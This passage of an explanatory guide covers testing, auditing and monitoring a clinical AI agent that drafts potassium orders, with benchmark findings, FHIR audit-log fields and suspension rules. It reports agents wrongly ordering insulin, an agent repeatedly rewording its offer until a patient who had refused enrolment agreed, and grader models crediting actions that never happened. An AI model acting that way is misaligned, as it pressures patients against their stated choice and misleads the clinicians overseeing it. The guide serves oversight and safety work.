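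Some of the grading was unreliable. A model graded nearly two-thirds of the criteria, and Dent rechecked 44 of them by applying fixed rules to the log. The two methods disagreed on 63 of 264 verdicts. In 46 of those, the model had given credit for an action that was not in the log.

Bugs in the test software also affected the scores. After Dent fixed six of them, GPT-5.4's pass rate rose from 4.6% to 12.6%, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 26.8% to 24.8%. Dent fixed all six together, so the effect of each fix is unknown. Before testing a model, a clinic should run a scripted series of correct calls and check that its test system passes them.

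Most HealthCraft tasks require the agent to act. Dent later added ten in which it should hold back, and tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 on them. In four of six runs on one task, the agents wrongly ordered an insulin infusion for a patient with alcoholic ketoacidosis, a buildup of acids after heavy drinking. The potassium tests need similar cases, such as one in which a colleague has already ordered the patient's repeat test.

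HealthCraft's tools reply instantly and never time out. They don't accept idempotency keys, and patients don't change while the agent works. A good score therefore isn't evidence that the clinic's settings for timeouts, retries or expiring approvals work. Searches also return at most ten results without indicating that more exist, so an agent can miss data that a better tool would have alerted it to.

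### Following written policies in χ-Bench

Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026), in *χ-Bench*, tested whether agents can follow a large set of written healthcare policies. Their handbook has 1,290 documents, and their 75 tasks cover three kinds of work:

- asking an insurer to approve a treatment
- reviewing such requests for the insurer
- enrolling patients in care programs and planning their care

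The evaluation covered 30 combinations of model and harness, each run three times per task. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, completed 28.0% of tasks in a single attempt and 18.7% in all three. A healthcare worker who had not helped build the benchmark completed 13 of 15 tasks, which suggests that the tasks are feasible, though one person's results are a weak baseline.

Chen and colleagues sorted the 5,886 failed runs by cause, partly with the help of a model:

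| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong medical or protocol judgment | 35.4% |
| Required final action never taken | 23.3% |
| Stuck, out of time or refused to act | 15.6% |
| Policy misread or not followed | 13.2% |
| Tool error | 10.7% |
| Invented information | 0.8% |
| Harness fault | 1.0% |

Nearly half of the runs in the "stuck" group reached the 30-minute time limit. In 337 failures, the agent kept rewording its offer until a patient who had refused a care program said yes. A log of completed steps would show these enrollments as successes.

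Removing the handbook's workflow section cut GPT-5.5's success on insurer reviews from 32.0% to 17.3%, but more policy text didn't always help. On requests for approval, the agent did slightly better with neither the workflow section nor the medical library than with only one of them, because partial guidance led it to keep checking instead of submitting.

Claude Opus 4.7's success rate fell from 32.0% to 2.7% when it handled 25 care-program cases in a single session instead of separately. This supports starting a separate run for each patient.

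A clinic can test its own policy with a set of synthetic patients whose results fall just below, at and just above each threshold. If the policy requires a same-day repeat test for potassium of 6.0 mmol/L or above, the set should include results of 5.9, 6.0 and 6.1. Chen and colleagues count any write outside the task's assigned patient or case as a failure, which is a good rule for the clinic to adopt.

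χ-Bench covers only text-based work in US managed care, without medical images or speech. A Claude model played the patients and the doctors on review calls, and real people may respond differently to pressure. A Claude model also graded the runs. When GLM-5.2 regraded them, the best combination's score fell from 28.0% to 21.8%.

Newer models may do better on both benchmarks, but tool use remains a weakness. In TeleMedBench, models consult with simulated patients and record orders, referrals and follow-up plans. The best configuration passed all three measures (clinical decisions, communication and tool use) in 23.4% of cases. Claude Opus 5 was among the leaders on clinical decisions but did poorly on tool use. TeleMedBench doesn't include new test results during a consultation, which are the most likely reason a potassium draft would become out of date.

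### What the audit log should contain

HIPAA requires audit controls but doesn't list the fields, so the clinic has to choose them. FHIR has a standard record for such events, AuditEvent, and HL7's *Resource AuditEvent* describes a draft of its next version. Most of the necessary information has a place in it:

| Information | Example | Place in AuditEvent |
|---|---|---|
| User | Dr. Lee | `agent` |
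| Agent and model version | Potassium agent 1.4, with the exact model name | Another `agent`, described as a device |
| Patient | ex-204 | `patient` |
| Purpose | Treatment | `authorization` |
| Call | Laboratory results since June | `action`, `entity` and `entity.query` |
| Approval | The rule that allowed it, or the person | `agent.policy` for a rule, another `agent` for a person |
| Result | Succeeded, 50 records returned | `outcome` and `entity.detail` |
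| Reason for stopping | Limit of 12 turns | `outcome.detail`, in a final entry for the run |

Field names vary by version. In the older release 4B, for example, HL7 uses `purposeOfEvent` for the purpose and `outcomeDesc` for details of the result. The log should also include a run number and the versions of the tools, rules and code systems, so that staff can find every patient affected by a faulty version.

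HL7 recommends logging each event in every system involved, so the harness and the record server should each keep a log. A program can compare the two logs daily. If the server logged a read under the agent's token that the harness did not, something may have used the token without going through the harness. If the harness logged a saved draft that the server did not, the order may be missing.

The people who run the agent should not be able to edit the logs. Duke sends Scout's prompts and responses to a separate logging system for protected health information. The logs need strict access rules, as do the agent's transcripts.

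FHIR's Provenance resource records how a piece of data came to exist, while AuditEvent can also record reads, refusals and failed calls. For the repeat potassium order, Provenance can list the agent as author, Dr. Lee as verifier and the result of 5.9 as an input. Health Samurai describes a system in two German practices, with about ten doctors, that saves AI output with a Provenance record after a doctor approves it.

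HL7's draft standard *AI Transparency on FHIR* requires an AI label but makes Provenance optional. The label doesn't show whether a clinician reviewed the record, so the potassium agent should save Provenance with every draft, and the record system should add Dr. Lee as verifier at signing.

### Measures to watch

| Measure | What a change may mean |
|---|---|
| Denied calls per 100 runs | A broken rule, a changed tool or an injected instruction |
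| Runs that reach a limit, by limit | Loops, slow servers or unusually complicated patients |
| Time from opening a draft to signing it | Clinicians may have stopped reading |
| Share of drafts that clinicians edit or reject | Worse drafts if it rises, better drafts or less careful review if it falls |
| Records read per run | A broken search or unnecessary reading |
| Identifier lookups | Silent access, which the agent's answers don't show |
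| High potassium results with no draft | Missing orders |
| Slowest 10% of runs | Delays that an average hides |

The number of denied calls can fall to zero because a rule has stopped working, so a program should send one forbidden request to the test copy every day and check that the harness refuses it. This check only helps if the test copy uses the same settings as the live system.

If Dr. Lee's typical approval time falls from 40 seconds to 4 and the share of edited drafts also falls, staff should compare some signed drafts with the chart before concluding that the agent has improved.

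Typical values aren't enough when testing or auditing an agent. Scout's median response time was about 40 seconds, but one task in ten took longer than 153 seconds. In Duke's cost records, tasks that searched a patient's whole history had a median cost of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for a 30-day search. Duke removed the whole-history shortcut, though users can still choose the dates themselves.

Any second model that checks the agent's work also needs monitoring. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends logs, version tracking and regular revalidation for such models.

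### When to suspend and when to retest

The clinic should write its suspension rules before release, when nobody is under pressure to keep the agent running. These are reasonable starting points for the potassium agent:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| One read or write in another patient's chart | Suspend all runs immediately |
| One active order or sent message without a clinician's action | Suspend all runs immediately |
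| One request under the agent's token that the harness did not log | Suspend all runs and revoke the tokens |
| A duplicate order, or a failed read reported as "none found" | Turn off drafting until staff find the cause |
| Limit hits at twice the trial rate over 100 runs | Return to checking every run |
| Audit log unavailable | Start no new runs |

To suspend the agent, staff should stop the harness and disable the agent's access at the authorization server. Stopping the harness matters because some record servers accept a revoked token until it expires. Staff then list any unsigned drafts, and clinicians review new potassium results by hand. The separate alert for high results keeps running. The clinician on duty needs the authority to suspend the agent at night without asking anyone, and staff should practice the procedure.

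Before restarting the agent, staff add a test that reproduces the fault and confirm that the corrected version passes it.

Changes to the system also call for new tests:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model or its settings | All fault tests, the 300-patient test, turn-limit trials and propose-only runs |
| Tool, harness or permission rule | All fault tests and a smaller set of normal runs |
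| Code edition | Searches for known tests, every code in the clinic's lists, and charts with older codes |
| Clinic protocol | Cases around each changed threshold, with new expected answers |

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) also gives model updates and clinical protocol changes as reasons to re-evaluate an agent. A clinic may not hear about every model update, so the harness should request a fixed version where the provider offers one, log the version named in each response, and stop if the version changes.

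When comparing a new model with the old one, the clinic should run both on the same synthetic patients. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) also compares models task by task, so that one doesn't look better just because it received easier tasks. Staff should then read every case in which the old model succeeded and the new one failed, even if the new one scores higher overall.
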